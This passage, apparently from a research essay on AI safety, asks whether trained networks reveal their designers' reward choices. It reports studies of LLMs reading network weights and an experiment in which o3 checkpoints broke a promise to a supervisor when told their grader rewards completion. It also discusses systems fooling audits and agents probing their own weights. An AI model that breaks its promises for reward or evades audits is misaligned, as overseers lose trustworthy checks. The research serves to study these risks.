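| Four games on a grid | GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | Chance with shuffled weights |
| Four games on a grid | Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | Chance with shuffled weights |
| Four games on a grid | Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 with shuffled weights |
| Four Atari games, memory as input | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 20 | Recognised both untrained networks |
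| Control tasks, 8 inputs and 4 actions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 20 | Recognised all 3 untrained networks |
| Control tasks, 10 inputs and 5 actions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 20 | Recognised all 3 untrained networks |

The shuffled weights are a good control because they keep the numbers and the network's shape but destroy the arrangement. The strongest readers must have used the arrangement, but they seem to have used it mainly to find out which inputs matter. Goworek and colleagues point out that a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of the first layer. When they trained networks on three games they had invented, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works, such as which action does what.

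Much of the remaining inference came from background knowledge. In the Atari test, Claude correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights, then matched them to memory maps it remembered for particular games. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted, and it failed all five times. In the control test with eight inputs and four actions, it answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks, usually because LunarLander has the same number of inputs and actions.

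*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the same mixture with image classifiers. After Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on a well-known image dataset, Claude still identified which four outputs belonged together. But it named them according to the usual order, so every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong. Ahmed also notes that the MIT prompt labelled the game networks' input channels, including one as "reward targets". In a search for shaping terms, that label would reveal part of the answer.

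Some results concern training itself. Claude correctly inferred from running averages stored in a network that training had stopped after about three updates. Kundu also fine-tuned three pairs of small language models, with one honest and one sycophantic model in each pair. Claude identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts without running either model, whereas Astra had failed all four times in the MIT version. Kundu had given Claude the models' vocabulary, which may have made the task easier. Both attempts on each pair relied on the same part of the network, so Kundu counts the six successes as three independent ones, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight. In an audit by Goworek and colleagues, Astra identified a language model with poisoned training data in all 10 runs, but never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

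These tests asked about a task, a trait or a planted fault. To test for a shaping term, a researcher could show the reader pairs of matched maze agents and ask which of the two trained with the extra term and whether that term was a bonus or a penalty. In half of the pairs, the term should be a bonus for standing next to lava, so that the reader can't guess the sign from its general knowledge that people dislike lava. The input channels would need neutral names. Specialised readers may do better than general ones. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trains language models as readers, starting with small matrix multiplications and ending with real networks. Each real network appears only once, so the reader can't memorise it. According to Ahmed, these readers simulate small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy when ordinary code does part of the arithmetic.

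Someone who successfully probed the maze agent would have inferred a designer's choice, but the agent itself would know no more than before. A language-model agent that can open its own weight file, however, could probe itself and make the same kind of inference. A developer who relied on such an agent not knowing about the choice would have to deny it access to its weights and to any twin.

### Telling a model what its grader rewards

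A language model doesn't need to discover that AI systems have designers, because the text it was trained on describes reinforcement learning and the people who do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far such a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

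Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. Each copy was then given a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

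| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In pilot experiments with a single authority, models that believed one authority wanted something often inferred that the others wanted it too. Setting the grader against the leadership rules out that explanation. Højmark and colleagues also ran a version in which the conflicts concerned harmless matters of coding style, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so reinforcement learning had increased the influence of beliefs about the grader in particular.

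However, the models learned the grader's criteria from the documents. The experiment shows what a model does with such knowledge, but gives no evidence that a model can recover it from the changes that reward made to its weights. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader, and the lava-avoiding agent shows no sign of doing either.

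They also report a finding by Anthropic that comes closer to the third and fourth premises. Linear probes on Claude Fable 5 distinguished easily exploited training environments from others, and the distinction grew during training. Editing the activations against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model therefore seems to have used a representation of its grader that nobody had planted with documents. But how easy a task is to exploit may be apparent from the task itself, so the result doesn't show that the model inferred a designer's wishes from its own weights.

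To test that inference, a researcher would have to leave out the documents. The researcher could train two copies of a language model in the emoji maze, punishing a different emoji for each copy, and then ask each one in a new conversation, without showing the maze, which emoji its training had punished. If the answers were correct more often than chance across enough pairs, the information must have come from the models' weights. A model might still have learned only to treat one emoji as worse than the other, and used its general knowledge of AI training to infer that this emoji had been punished. Even that would be a problem for a developer who wanted the model to stay ignorant of its training.

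### What a leakage measurement could certify

A low leakage score doesn't show that a system has no model of people, because anything the shaped and unshaped systems share cancels out. Two language models, one fine-tuned with a lava penalty and one without, could show no leakage even though both contained detailed models of human psychology from pretraining. Conversely, a maze agent could show a lot of leakage without containing any such model. Facts about the training data are more informative. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video.

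A probe also gives only a lower limit on what a network has absorbed. An upper limit can come from the reward formula itself. Suppose the designer settles the mazes, the network and the training method beforehand, and then chooses only the shaping term F. The trained weights W can't contain more information about that choice than the choice had to begin with:

I(F; W) ≤ H(F)

If the designer picks one of 16 equally likely penalties, training can give the agent at most 4 bits of information about the choice, however long it lasts. Human feedback can carry much more, up to 10,000 bits for 10,000 yes-or-no ratings. A few bits can still be important, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's example, where an objective and its reverse differ by only one bit.

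Leakage measurements could be more useful for planning audits. Suppose inspectors plan to approve an agent if its routes avoid lava. If the agent was trained with a lava penalty, passing the audit shows mainly that training worked, and the audit is no longer an independent check. This problem arises even if the agent has no concept of an inspector or a designer, so it doesn't depend on the last two premises. Inspectors could compare shaped and unshaped agents to learn which of their criteria the training had already targeted, and then add others.

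The measurement would be less reliable if developers used it to choose which agents to keep. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that repeatedly rejecting and repairing systems that fail an audit may favour systems that fool it, though they expect this pressure to be weaker than optimisation within the system. Similarly, a developer who retrained agents until a probe found no leakage might select agents whose traces the probe misses. A second probe, not used in the selection, would be a useful check.

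The usual measurement doesn't apply to Byrnes's oracle, because the oracle's training uses no reward. But Byrnes suggests that programmers might have to direct the system's "attention" by choosing which parts of the world it should model most accurately. That choice would also put a designer's wish into training, and researchers could look for its trace by comparing systems trained with different choices.

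Even a perfect result would leave open whether the system has a model of itself. Researchers could investigate that by probing whether the system distinguishes its own text from similar text by others. A positive result would be evidence against self-unawareness unless differences in style could explain it, but a negative result would not show that the system is self-unaware. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a system often predicts the world better if it represents itself as something that affects the world, and saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would do so. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples was not obviously self-unaware. He replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), but according to a later note on that post, he is no longer excited about the direction.
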